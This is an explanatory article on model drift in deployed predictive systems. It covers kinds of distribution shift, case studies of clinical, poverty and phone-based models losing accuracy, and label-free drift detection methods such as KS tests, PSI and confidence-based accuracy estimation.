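# Model drift in deployed predictive systems and the role of independent ground truth

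## What a deployed model assumes and which changes break it

Model drift is the loss of accuracy in a deployed predictive model when the world it predicts changes and the model stays the same. A bank's model of who will repay a loan, a hospital's model of which patients will get worse and a statistical office's model of which households are poor are all based on past cases. Each captures how known facts about a case, such as income, blood pressure or roof material, were related to an outcome at the time of data collection. When that relationship changes, or when different kinds of cases start to arrive, the predictions can get worse, often without an error message.

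The obvious way to check a deployed model is to measure the outcome in some new cases and compare it with the predictions. Such measurements are ground truth, and they are independent if neither their values nor the choice of cases to measure depends on the model. They take time and money, though, and organisations often build a model to avoid having to make them. Many researchers therefore study how much can be learned about a model's performance from its inputs and outputs alone. Whether independent ground truth is the main safeguard against drift, or only one of several, depends on what can go wrong after the model goes into use.

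### Training, testing and use

A predictive model is a function f that turns an input x into a prediction f(x) of an outcome y. The input usually consists of several measurements, which statisticians call covariates and engineers call features. Developers train the model on past cases for which they know both x and y. The recorded outcome of a case is its label.

A loss function L(y, f(x)) scores each prediction against its label. In the simplest version the loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Training adjusts f until the average loss over the training cases is low, but the quantity developers care about is the risk, the average loss over all the cases the model will meet. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, write it as

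R(f) = ∫ L(y, f(x)) p(x, y) dx dy

where p(x, y) is the joint distribution, that is, how often each combination of input and outcome turns up. With the 0-or-1 loss the risk is just the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk.

Nobody can compute the risk exactly without having all the cases. The average loss on the training cases is a poor substitute, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in them. Developers therefore hold back some labelled cases and score the finished model on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. If the model gets 940 of 1,000 held-out cases right, its estimated accuracy is 94%, with a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points.

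The held-out cases came from the same pool as the training cases, so the 94% figure estimates accuracy for the joint distribution p(x, y) that produced that pool. It applies to next year's cases only if they come from the same distribution. Testing on 100,000 old cases would measure the old accuracy very precisely but leave the new accuracy as uncertain as before.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) points out that internal validation, which tests a model on data from the development source, targets exactly the population the developers started with. Testing elsewhere is better, but according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, a single outside study covers only one place, one period and one group of patients. In *Developing clinical prediction models*, Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024) describe temporal validation,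 in which researchers develop the model on patients who enrolled earlier and test it on those who enrolled later. Passing this test shows that the model worked in one past period, but doesn't guarantee that it will work in the next.

The discussion so far assumes that the labels are correct. The international standard ISO/IEC *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines ground truth as the value of the target variable for an item of labelled data, and adds in a note that this value need not match the real one. That definition is too loose for checking a deployed model, because a label that came from another prediction can agree with the model simply by sharing its mistakes. In the stricter sense, ground truth means labels obtained by measuring the outcome itself, such as a biopsy result rather than a second program's reading of the same scan.

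### Three kinds of change

The joint distribution splits into two factors in either of two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the mix of inputs, p(y) is the frequency of each outcome, p(y|x) is the chance of an outcome given the input, and p(x|y) is the mix of inputs among cases with the same outcome. Researchers classify changes by which factor varies and which stays fixed.

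Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, give the example of a model that identifies opinions about a politician in tweets. After Twitter raised its limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017, the model received longer texts, but the extra length did not make a comment more likely to be favourable.

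Under label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. During an epidemic, for example, more patients have the disease, but those who have it show the same symptoms as before.

Concept drift is a change in how the outcome depends on the input. It happens, for example, when a virus mutates and produces different symptoms, or when psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis and the same patient gets a different label.

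Moreno-Torres and colleagues tie the first two definitions to the direction of causation. They use "covariate shift" only for problems in which the inputs cause the outcome, and "label shift" only for problems in which the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. They reason that the mechanism linking cause to effect tends to stay the same when the distribution of causes changes. The direction of causation is a useful guide to which assumption is plausible in a given case, but it doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

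The definitions of these shifts overlap. Label shift also changes p(y|x), as González and colleagues stress. In an epidemic, for example, the same cough is more likely to mean the disease. By Bayes' rule, label shift multiplies the odds of the outcome by the same factor at every value of x, and that factor depends only on the old and new outcome frequencies. The term "concept drift" is best reserved for changes in p(y|x) that no such factor explains. Covariate shift and label shift can also overlap. If the input fully determines the outcome, a single change can meet both definitions.

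Real changes also mix different kinds of shift. A recession can alter both who applies for loans and how reliably a given kind of applicant repays. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both factors change because they considered them rarer and not yet solvable. The second reason is more convincing. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, notes criticism that covariate shift and label shift alone do not cover common practical tasks, and studies a broader class that contains both.

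Terms for drift are used inconsistently, so readers should check definitions before comparing results. "Model drift" and "data drift" have no fixed meaning. Some writers use them for lost accuracy, others for any change in the data, and others for a change in the inputs alone. The use of "concept drift" is even less consistent. Work on data streams commonly applies it to every kind of change, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) observes, whereas *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) restricts it to a change in p(y|x) and calls a change in p(x) "feature drift". Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and global drift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a published definition of covariate shift in which p(y|x) changes, although the usual definition requires it to stay the same.

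### A worked example

Suppose x takes only two values. It is 1 in 20% of cases. The outcome occurs in 90% of cases with x = 1 and in 5% of cases with x = 0, so it occurs in 22% of cases overall. The model predicts the outcome whenever x = 1 and predicts its absence otherwise. It is right in 90% of the first group and 95% of the second:

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.94

Now suppose x = 1 becomes half of all cases and nothing else changes. This is covariate shift, and accuracy becomes 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.95, or 92.5%. The loss is small because only the mix of cases has changed, while the model's error rate at each value of x has stayed the same. Covariate shift alone therefore can't reduce this model's accuracy below 90%, the lower of the two rates.

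If the 90% in the original example falls to 50% while the inputs stay the same, the change is concept drift. Accuracy is now 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.95, or 86%. Because x is still 1 in 20% of cases, the model still predicts the outcome in 20% of cases. Every statistic of the inputs and the model's outputs is unchanged, so only new labels could reveal the drift. The 86% figure also understates the damage, because the outcome now occurs in 14% of cases and a rule that always predicted its absence would also score 86%. At launch, the model beat that rule by 16 points.

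In this example of label shift, the outcome rises from 22% to 44% of cases, while the mix of inputs within each outcome stays the same. Accuracy drops to 90.6%. The chance of the outcome rises from 90% to 96% where x = 1 and from 5% to 13% where x = 0.

Accuracy is a crude summary because it counts only right and wrong predictions. For the many models that give a probability, discrimination and calibration also matter. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. The usual measure for a yes-or-no outcome is the c-statistic, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting half. A model that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Calibration is how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, the outcome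 should occur in about 30% of cases that get a score of 30%. Efthimiou and colleagues list calibration tests of varying strictness, from comparing the average prediction with the average outcome to drawing a curve across the whole range of scores.

The model in the example outputs 90% when x = 1 and 5% when x = 0, and both values are exactly right at launch. The table shows how each change affects the model.

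| Situation | Share with x = 1 | Outcome rate if x = 1 | Outcome rate if x = 0 | Accuracy | c-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 20% | 90% | 5% | 94% | 0.90 |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 90% | 5% | 92.5% | 0.93 |
| Label shift | 37% | 96% | 13% | 90.6% | 0.90 |
| Concept drift | 20% | 50% | 5% | 86% | 0.80 |

Covariate shift leaves calibration perfect and improves discrimination, even though accuracy falls. Label shift breaks calibration, so the scores of 90% and 5% are now both too low. The ranking is as good as before, because the c-statistic compares cases with the outcome to cases without it, and neither group has changed internally. González and colleagues note that a model cannot normally be well calibrated on two samples that differ by label shift. Concept drift here damages both calibration and discrimination. A hospital that tracked only the c-statistic would have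 missed the label shift, and doctors who relied on the probabilities would have treated too few patients.

The example understates the harm covariate shift can do, because both values of x were common in training and the model had learned each of them properly. A real model with hundreds of inputs has regions of input space with very few training cases, where its predictions are not much better than guesses. If the mix of inputs moves towards such a region, the loss can be large even though p(y|x) has not changed.

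### Faults that resemble drift

Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to any change in the world. Suppose a faulty data feed in the example records x = 0 for a quarter of the cases in which x is really 1. Accuracy falls from 94% to 90%. Among cases recorded as x = 0, the outcome rate doubles from 5% to 10%, which looks just like concept drift in the stored data. The right response is to fix the feed. Retraining would fit the model to the faulty data, and the model would be wrong again once the feed was fixed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, lists worsening data quality and failed upstream systems separately from relationships that no longer hold. González and colleagues instead count a damaged sensor as a kind of covariate shift, but that fits only if the outcome still depends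 on the recorded input as before, which it does not in this example.

An overfitted model has learned accidents of its training data, so from the first day it does badly on new cases, even those from the same week and source. Efthimiou and colleagues call the gap between performance on the training data and true performance "optimism". Testing the model on data that played no part in its development exposes this gap before launch.

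A held-out test, however, cannot reveal that the training sample never resembled the real cases. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The startup had blood from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used university students as the healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and other factors unrelated to the disease, and it would have passed any test on held-out samples from the same collection. It would have failed in the clinic immediately, even if nothing had changed since the samples were collected.

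Finally, the model itself may change. A supplier that sells predictions to an organisation may replace f with a new function while p(x, y) stays the same. The buyer can easily check for this by resubmitting a fixed batch of old inputs every week. If the outputs change, and the model normally gives repeatable answers, the supplier has altered something. If the outputs match but accuracy on new cases is still falling, the cause is in the data feed or in the world.

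## How models lose accuracy after deployment and why the loss is hard to foresee

Most changes that make a deployed model less accurate are outside its developers' control. Customers pick up new habits, an epidemic keeps patients away from clinics, or a laboratory starts using a different formula. How fast accuracy falls, and whether anyone could have predicted it, depends a good deal on the cause.

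### Causes

**Changes in behaviour.** Mobile phone records can indicate how wealthy a person is. In one group of users in Haiti, the phones of the richest third connected to nearly three times as many different cell towers on weekdays as those of the poorest third. *Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024) examines a model that used such records and lists the spread of WhatsApp among the possible reasons for the model's decline. A phone company can record who calls whom on its own network, how often and for how long, but when the same people talk over WhatsApp, it can record only where they are and how much data they use. How much of the decline this explains has not been tested.

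**Sudden shocks.** In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a system that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the system had begun to raise false alarms. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) describes this case and reports wider disruption in its own data, mostly from Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Visits to doctors' offices and emergency departments fell, and the share of patients who had a colonoscopy within three months dropped from 1.2% to 0.8%. Insurance claims for diabetes and high blood pressure also fell, yet prescriptions for drugs that treat them rose. This was probably because patients were skipping routine appointments, not because the illnesses had become rarer. A model that relied on recorded diagnoses would have classed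 some of these patients as healthier than they were.

Criminals change their methods to get around defences, which can make fraud models less accurate. From 2015, American banks and shops adopted payment cards with chips, which are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes, and criminals shifted towards online purchases, where the chip isn't used. A model trained on earlier fraud would have learned the signs of a copied card being used in a shop, which had become less useful. Criminals can also test a model with small purchases and repeat whatever gets through, so its errors tend to grow where it is weakest. The studies of decay described below cover health, poverty, weather, flights and share prices but not fraud, so their figures are a poor guide to how fast a fraud model decays.

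**Changes in recording.** The meaning of a database field can change. Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by the estimated glomerular filtration rate, which laboratories calculate from a blood test. A value below 60 indicates kidney disease of at least moderate severity. In Ji and colleagues' data, many laboratories switched from one formula to another between 2017 and 2018, and each formula's results were recorded under a separate code. If a model trained in 2017 to predict low values under the old code correctly identified a patient with failing kidneys in 2018, its prediction could still count as wrong because the result now appeared under the new code. The model for the new code had learned from the few laboratories that switched early, and it missed many low values in 2018.

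Ji and colleagues solved this by merging the six codes into a single outcome. The merged outcome's frequency stayed between about 2.5% and 3.1% over the years, and models trained in 2017 and 2018 both reached a c-statistic of about 0.91 on the 2018 data. The model was sound but the labels had changed, so anyone who scored it against fresh labels without checking how laboratories produced them would have wrongly discarded it.

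Some recording changes are harder to undo. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, an article on radiology practice, mentions new imaging equipment, changes in hospital workflow and changes in which visible features radiologists accept as signs of disease. Merging codes cannot fix the last change, because the same image now gets a different diagnosis.

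### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Researchers also classify drift by its timing. The switch of kidney formula was sudden at each laboratory. *Handling Concept Drift for Predictions in Business Process Mining* (2020) lists sensor failure as another sudden case, although that is a data fault rather than true drift. The move to WhatsApp was gradual. Electricity demand drifts in a recurring pattern because it depends on the hour, the day of the week and the month, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) note in *DDG-DA*.

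The pattern of drift over time determines which old data are still useful. After a sudden change, all earlier data may be misleading. During a gradual change, last month's data are slightly out of date but better than last year's. When drift recurs, such as in a yearly cycle, data from last January may be a better guide to this January than data from October.

Whether a cycle counts as drift depends on the model's inputs. Suppose a model predicts electricity demand from temperature alone. On a mild day, demand may be higher in December than in June because people need more light, so the relationship between temperature and demand appears to change twice a year. If developers add the month as an input, the model can learn both relationships and the apparent concept drift disappears. Many other changes also reflect circumstances that the inputs do not capture, but they are harder to foresee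 than a change of season.

### Four clinical systems that nobody changed

Decay is hard to measure in a model that its owners keep adjusting, because nobody can tell how the original would have performed. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) therefore studies four clinical systems whose parameters, inputs, alarm thresholds and purpose had stayed the same. All four ran in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, and each made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. The paper compares validation results from before launch with performance in the first six months of use and in the period after that.

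The study measured discrimination with the c-statistic and calibration mainly with the calibration slope. To calculate the slope, an analyst converts each predicted probability p into log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and fits a line that relates them to the log-odds of the actual outcome. The ideal slope is 1. A lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, so the model exaggerates differences between patients.

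| System | What it predicts | c-statistic: validation, first six months, later | Calibration slope: validation, first six months, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B | Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C | Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D | Adverse outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

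In Systems A and B, the c-statistic fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, which is within the margin of error, but the calibration slope fell by 0.13, well outside it. By the later period, when System A predicted a tenfold difference in odds between two groups of patients, the actual difference was only about fivefold. The calibration intercept, which should be close to 0, had also fallen to −0.36, which usually means that predicted risks are too high on average. A ward that used the scores only to decide which patients to see first would have noticed little change initially, but one that called a doctor whenever the risk passed a fixed threshold would have called too often.

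System D does not fit this pattern. It lost the most discrimination and the least calibration of the four, and its c-statistic had already dropped by 0.03 in the first six months. The c-statistic and the slope are on different scales, so saying that calibration declined first can only mean that its decline was the first to become statistically clear. This result held on average when Kopanitsa redefined the early period as three or nine months.

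Kopanitsa then looked for conditions that accompanied the falling slopes. The slopes were most strongly linked to missing inputs in Systems A, B and C, and to changes in which inputs were available in System D. The missing inputs in Systems A and B were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and forms that staff had not completed. Late data was also linked to worse calibration in every system except C, but changes in patient demographics had almost no link to calibration. In pooled analyses that left out one system at a time, indicators of data flow accounted for 21% to 28% of the variation in the slope, and indicators of patient mix for 5% to 7%.

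These are associations from four systems in one organisation, with fewer than 100 monthly observations in total. A third factor, such as busier wards, could have both delayed the paperwork and changed the outcomes. But if the link is causal, much of the loss came from how the hospital supplied data to the models, and improving that supply might have prevented it without retraining.

### Poverty models that go out of date

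Stale inputs also matter in social welfare, where more than fifty low- and middle-income countries use proxy means tests to decide which households get benefits. These formulas estimate a household's consumption from facts that are easy to check, such as its size, its roof material and whether it owns a television. Using surveys from six countries, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock estimated in *Moving targets* that accuracy falls by 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points for every year without an update. They also found that governments typically update the tests only every five to eight years.

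A preliminary full draft by Aiken and colleagues describes the method. The surveys covered Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Peru, Tanzania and Uganda between 2008 and 2019, and interviewers returned to the same households three to five times. The researchers trained a model on three-quarters of the households in one round, applied it to the characteristics the remaining quarter reported in that round, and compared the predictions with the consumption those households reported in a later round. They repeated this with 100 random splits.

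For a programme aimed at the poorest 30% of households, even an up-to-date test misses 37.1% of those it should reach. Each year of delay adds about 1.7 percentage points, so after five years the test misses nearly 46%. A one-page published version, limited to four African countries, gives the same yearly increase but a higher starting figure of 42.4%.

Both the formula and the information about each household age during those years. Aiken and colleagues separated the two effects by combining formulas and household data of different ages. Stale household data added 1.85 percentage points of error a year, and a stale formula added 0.65. The combined effect is not simply the sum of the two, because an old formula fits old data fairly well. Only the error from the stale formula is model drift in the strict sense. Most of the added error came from outdated household data, and even perfect retraining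 of the formula would not have removed it.

More elaborate algorithms were slightly more accurate at the start but decayed in much the same way. Decay varied much more by country, with the yearly rise in errors ranging from 0.8 percentage points in Tanzania to 3.9 in Uganda. Aiken and colleagues cite earlier studies with similarly mixed results. One in Burkina Faso found a rise of about 2 points a year, while two in Bolivia and Sri Lanka found little decay over one to three years. They suggest that the Bolivian and Sri Lankan studies had too little data and covered too short a period to detect a small effect.

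The Haitian phone study has a more puzzling result. Barriga-Cabanillas and colleagues matched 505 people to their phone records twice, first around a survey in 2018 and again before a follow-up in April 2021. They measured wealth with an index of 14 household possessions. Their abstract reports that the model trained on the first survey predicted wealth 15% to 30% less well than a model trained on the second. Their results table does not support that comparison:

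| Model | Tested on | Correlation with actual wealth | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on first survey | First survey | 0.438 | 0.192 |
| Trained on first survey | Second survey | 0.366 | 0.130 |
| Trained on second survey | Second survey | 0.318 | 0.101 |

Between the surveys, the old model's correlation fell by 16% and its R², the share of the variation in wealth that the model explains, fell by 32%. The published range probably comes from these two figures. The old model still did better than the new model on the second survey.

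The comparison may make the old model look better than it was, because it had been trained on the same 505 people, whereas the new model was tested on people left out of its training. Even so, the new model's score of only 0.318 suggests that wealth had become harder to predict from phone records. A shift from phone calls to WhatsApp could explain this. So could a change in what the index measured, since the share of these households with electrical appliances rose from 25% to 54%. In either case, retraining on the same kind of records could not have restored the accuracy of 2018.

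### How common decay is

The Haitian table shows that "decay" can mean either that a model does worse than it used to or that it does worse than a new model would now. Large comparisons give very different impressions depending on which of these they measure.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, used the first meaning. They applied four standard kinds of model to 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, which makes 128 combinations. They trained each model on one year of data ending at a random date t₀ and tested it on data from dT days later. They then calculated the relative error

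E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and outcomes. A value of 2 means that this error has doubled since training. Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of the combinations, even though they had chosen datasets without abrupt changes and models that predicted well at the start.

Ji and colleagues used the second meaning in a study of 242 medical outcomes, such as a diagnosis or an abnormal test result within three months, using the insurance records of more than 1.6 million patients. For each outcome and year, they trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tested both on patients from the current year. They counted a shift only if the newer model's c-statistic was higher by more than 0.01 and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. They found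 shifts in 98 of 1,010 comparisons (9.7%). Of these, 62 were in the pandemic year 2020, and 32 of the other 36 concerned laboratory results.

The two definitions can give different results for the same model. When Ji and colleagues also counted drops from the previous year's performance, they flagged 72 cases, 35 of which showed no shift by their own test. In one of those 35, a blood-clotting result had become harder for both old and new models to predict. The reverse happened with colonoscopies in 2020. The 2019 model did better in 2020 than it had in 2019, so a hospital tracking its performance would have seen no problem, but a model trained on 2020 data did even better.

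This difference in definition explains part of the gap between 91% and 9.7%. Age matters too, because the models of Ji and colleagues were only a year old, while Vela and colleagues followed some of theirs for several years. The choice of datasets also contributed. Eleven of the 32 contained share prices, and a random forest, one of the four kinds of model, predicts by averaging past values. It can never predict a price higher than any in its training data, so if a share keeps rising, the predictions will eventually be too low. The 91% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a typical deployed model needs replacing.

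Average accuracy across all patients can hide a loss of accuracy for some of them. Ji and colleagues trained a model to find patients for whom last year's predictions were worse than this year's, then tested whether the difference held up in patients the model had not seen. They found at least one affected group in 93.0% of the comparisons, so stable overall accuracy is weak evidence that a model still works for everyone. The figure doesn't mean that most patients received worse predictions, because the search targeted the worst-affected patients and could use the outcome itself to define them.

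Vela and colleagues also found that a model can fail suddenly while the data change slowly. On one dataset, a neural network predicted well for about a year before its errors rose sharply, while a simpler linear model stayed accurate. Nothing in the data marked the moment of failure. A likely explanation is that the inputs slowly moved outside the range the network had learned, where a flexible model's predictions can be almost anything. In other cases, including models of patient traffic and weather, errors hardly changed for several years even though the data visibly shifted.

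### Why past data give little warning

Training data show how inputs and outcomes were related under past conditions. Many different models can fit those data equally well but make different predictions under other conditions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores. Developers may get one of these models rather than another because of arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training.

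Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. The number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

where N is the population, S the number of people who can still catch the disease, β the rate of transmission and D the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone can still catch it, so S is close to N and the equation reduces to

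dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I

Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. For example, a growth rate of 0.1 per day fits both a disease with β = 0.6 and D = 2 and one with β = 0.15 and D = 20. Their early curves are practically identical, but infections peak at about 1.5% of the population in the first case and about 30% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the starting guess for D determined which forecast the training produced, and that the predicted peaks could differ by orders of magnitude.

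The disease behaves the same way throughout this example, and the forecasts diverge only because the epidemic reaches a stage that the early data did not cover. Outside knowledge of how long patients stay infectious would have helped, but more data from the first weeks would not have helped much.

The same problem appeared in a model of acute kidney injury built on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions that differed only in the type of network and the random starting values. On ordinary test data, the versions scored between 34.59 and 36.61, where higher is better. The researchers then altered the test records by moving all events to a different time of day and removing blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Both changes resemble what happens when a hospital reorganises its rounds, and neither affects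 a patient's kidneys.

All the scores fell and spread further apart. Two versions that differed only in their random starting values changed their decisions for mostly different patients. Some versions evidently relied heavily on when doctors ordered tests, and others less so. The ordinary evaluation could not reveal this difference because the timing of tests and the patient's condition were correlated in the original records. The changes were artificial, so the experiment cannot show how often real hospitals cause such failures. The scenario is at least realistic, given the links Kopanitsa found between calibration and missing or late inputs.

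D'Amour and colleagues recommend that developers run such stress tests before launch and reject the versions that do badly, but they also found that success on one test is often a poor predictor of success on another. To choose the right tests, developers need some idea of what will change.

A contest run by the World Bank shows how difficult it is to choose a model without knowing how it will perform on later data. The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* describes how entrants trained models on three household surveys that recorded consumption, then estimated poverty rates in three newer surveys from which the organisers had removed the consumption data. Each entrant could submit many models but had to name one as the final entry. During the contest, entrants received scores only for a validation set from 2015 to 2018, but the final ranking depended on data from 2022, after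 the pandemic.

Nearly half the entrants did not choose their best model. Of those who could have finished in the top ten with their best submission, only one did. Validation scores still helped separate good models from bad ones, but small differences between good models often vanished or reversed in the 2022 data.

Some of these wrong choices would have happened even without drift, because picking the best of several near-equal models is partly luck. Telling how many were due to drift would require a matching contest on test data from the same years. The direction of the errors is stronger evidence of drift. Models that used standard facts such as education, housing and employment often implied that poverty had fallen when it had risen, whereas random errors would have gone both ways. One possible reason, according to the World Bank, is that a model that relies on employment will miss new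 poverty if people keep their jobs but their real wages collapse. Most standard predictors share this weakness in a crisis, because housing, education and household size barely change when incomes drop. The organisers had also concealed which countries the data came from, so entrants could not check their estimates against economic news, as a statistical office would.

Even a well-chosen model can lose accuracy because of decisions other people make after it is deployed. Ji and colleagues found that inpatient consultations fell from 0.52% to 0.35% of cases in 2019. Among patients with congestive heart failure, the rate fell much further, from 7.5% to 1.8%. They attribute this to Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, which had stopped paying for such consultations. The patients were as ill as before, but a diagnosis of heart failure had lost most of its value for predicting a consultation,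 and nobody could have foreseen the payment change by analyzing earlier medical records.

Somebody usually knows about such a decision before it takes effect. Billing departments read payment rules, laboratory managers choose formulas, and in April 2020 US health authorities issued guidelines on postponing non-urgent care. If the people responsible for a model also find out, they can expect trouble on a given date, but they still won't know how much. They can't tell from a payment rule how many doctors will stop ordering consultations, or for which patients.

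### What can be forecast

Some drift is regular enough to predict, and seasonal change is the standard example, as *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) notes. Li and colleagues tried to forecast drift in share prices, electricity demand and solar radiation. They plotted how the data in each field changed from one period to the next. Most changes were small and followed a path, with only occasional jumps.

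A model retrained every month on recent data is always slightly out of date, because the data keep changing while it is in use. Li and colleagues try to close this gap with a second model, which learns how the data changed in the past and weights each old case so that the weighted cases resemble the data it predicts for next month. The main model then trains on the weighted cases. In the share-price test, Li and colleagues trained the second model on data from 2011 to 2015 and tested it on data from 2016 to 2020. The method improved forecasts in all three fields tested and with several kinds of forecasting model.

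The method reweights old cases, so it cannot prepare a model for a relationship that appears in none of them. In the share-price test, the available cases covered only the previous two years. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not handle drift that is always sudden and follows no pattern. The three fields they studied also have strong daily or yearly cycles, and the true price, demand or sunshine becomes known soon after each forecast. The second model therefore had years of outcomes to learn from, whereas a poverty agency that measures consumption once every five years has no comparable record.

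Such an agency could still plan for an average rate of decay, using the estimate of 1.7 percentage points a year to set a reasonable first budget for new surveys. But errors rose almost five times as fast in Uganda as in Tanzania, and the agency would have to measure consumption again to find out which of the two its own country resembled.

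## What can be detected without new labels

A fraud team usually learns whether a card payment was genuine 30 to 180 days after a model approved it, and a lender may wait 12 to 36 months to find out whether a borrower repays. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this wait the blind period. Until the labels arrive, the operator has only the new inputs and the model's outputs, which label-free monitoring checks for signs that accuracy has fallen. Some methods test whether the inputs have changed, others estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, and others measure how often similar models disagree.

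### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one input at a time. Let F(v) be the share of cases with a value of v or less. The test statistic is the widest gap between the old and new shares:

D = max over v of |F_new(v) − F_old(v)|

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D, is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two groups. If 40% of last year's loan applicants and 52% of this year's earn $50,000 or less, and the gap is no wider at any other income, D is 0.12. The monitor raises an alarm when D is larger than chance would explain. At the 5% level, with n cases in each group, the limit is about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.061 for 1,000 cases and 0.006 for 100,000. If a model has 100 inputs and each is tested at this level, about five tests would raise an alarm by chance alone. The Bonferroni correction reduces these false alarms by dividing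 the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05% for each test.

Credit scoring often relies on the population stability index (PSI) instead. An analyst divides the range of an input into bins and calculates the share of old cases, e_i, and of new cases, a_i, in each bin i:

PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) ln(a_i / e_i)

The index is 0 if all the shares match and grows as they move apart. A common rule of thumb treats a value above 0.2 as drift, and Solozobov uses 0.25 for credit. Neither threshold has a fixed relation to accuracy. In the earlier example with a single two-valued input, PSI is 0.42 for the covariate shift, 0.15 for the label shift and 0 for the concept drift, while accuracy falls by 1.5, 3.4 and 8 percentage points. PSI is therefore higher for the changes that reduce accuracy less, and only the covariate shift, which reduces it least, exceeds either threshold.

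Tests of single inputs can also miss a change in how the inputs relate to each other. If age and income stop rising together among applicants, but the distribution of each stays the same, no single-input test would detect the change. Two measures, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the earth mover's distance, compare whole cases instead. MMD uses the similarity between pairs of cases. If nothing has changed, an old case should on average be as similar to a new case as to another old one. The earth mover's distance is the least total movement needed to turn one set of cases into the other.

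Both measures are slow on large datasets. Computing time grows with the square of the number of cases for MMD and with the cube for the earth mover's distance, and the usual significance test repeats the calculation many times on shuffled data. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025), a paper from American Express, splits the data into batches instead. It measures the distance from each batch of training cases to a batch of other old cases and to a batch of new cases, then uses a paired t-test to check whether the two distances differ on average. Splitting 5,000 cases into 50 batches of 100 makes the earth mover's calculation about 2,500 times faster, not counting the time saved on shuffling. In simulations with a fixed amount of computing time, batching detected more drift than the usual test.

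Solozobov tested PSI and three other monitors on 1.37 million loans that the American lender Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. After training a simple model on the 2008 loans, Solozobov compared each later year's values for six inputs, including income and credit score, with the 2008 values. The PSI was already 0.51 in 2009 and reached 1.96 in 2018, so an alarm set at 0.25 would have been on for all ten years. The borrowers really had changed, and the default rate rose from 13% to 25% over the same period. But because the alarm would already have been on, it could not have signalled a new problem. When Solozobov added heavy random noise to income and two other inputs, the PSI for 2013 rose only from 1.89 to 1.94.

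Few lenders would keep a 2008 model for a decade, so this was a stress test. Comparing each year with the year before would probably have produced fewer alarms, but a slow drift might never have crossed the threshold.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Most classifiers give a probability for each possible outcome, and the highest of these is the model's confidence in its prediction. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence. If it is 90%, about 90% of the predictions should be right. This works only if the model is well calibrated on the new cases, which drift tends to prevent.

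Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), a method that Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, needs a weaker assumption. It starts with labelled old cases that played no part in training and finds a threshold t such that

share of old cases with confidence below t = error rate on old cases

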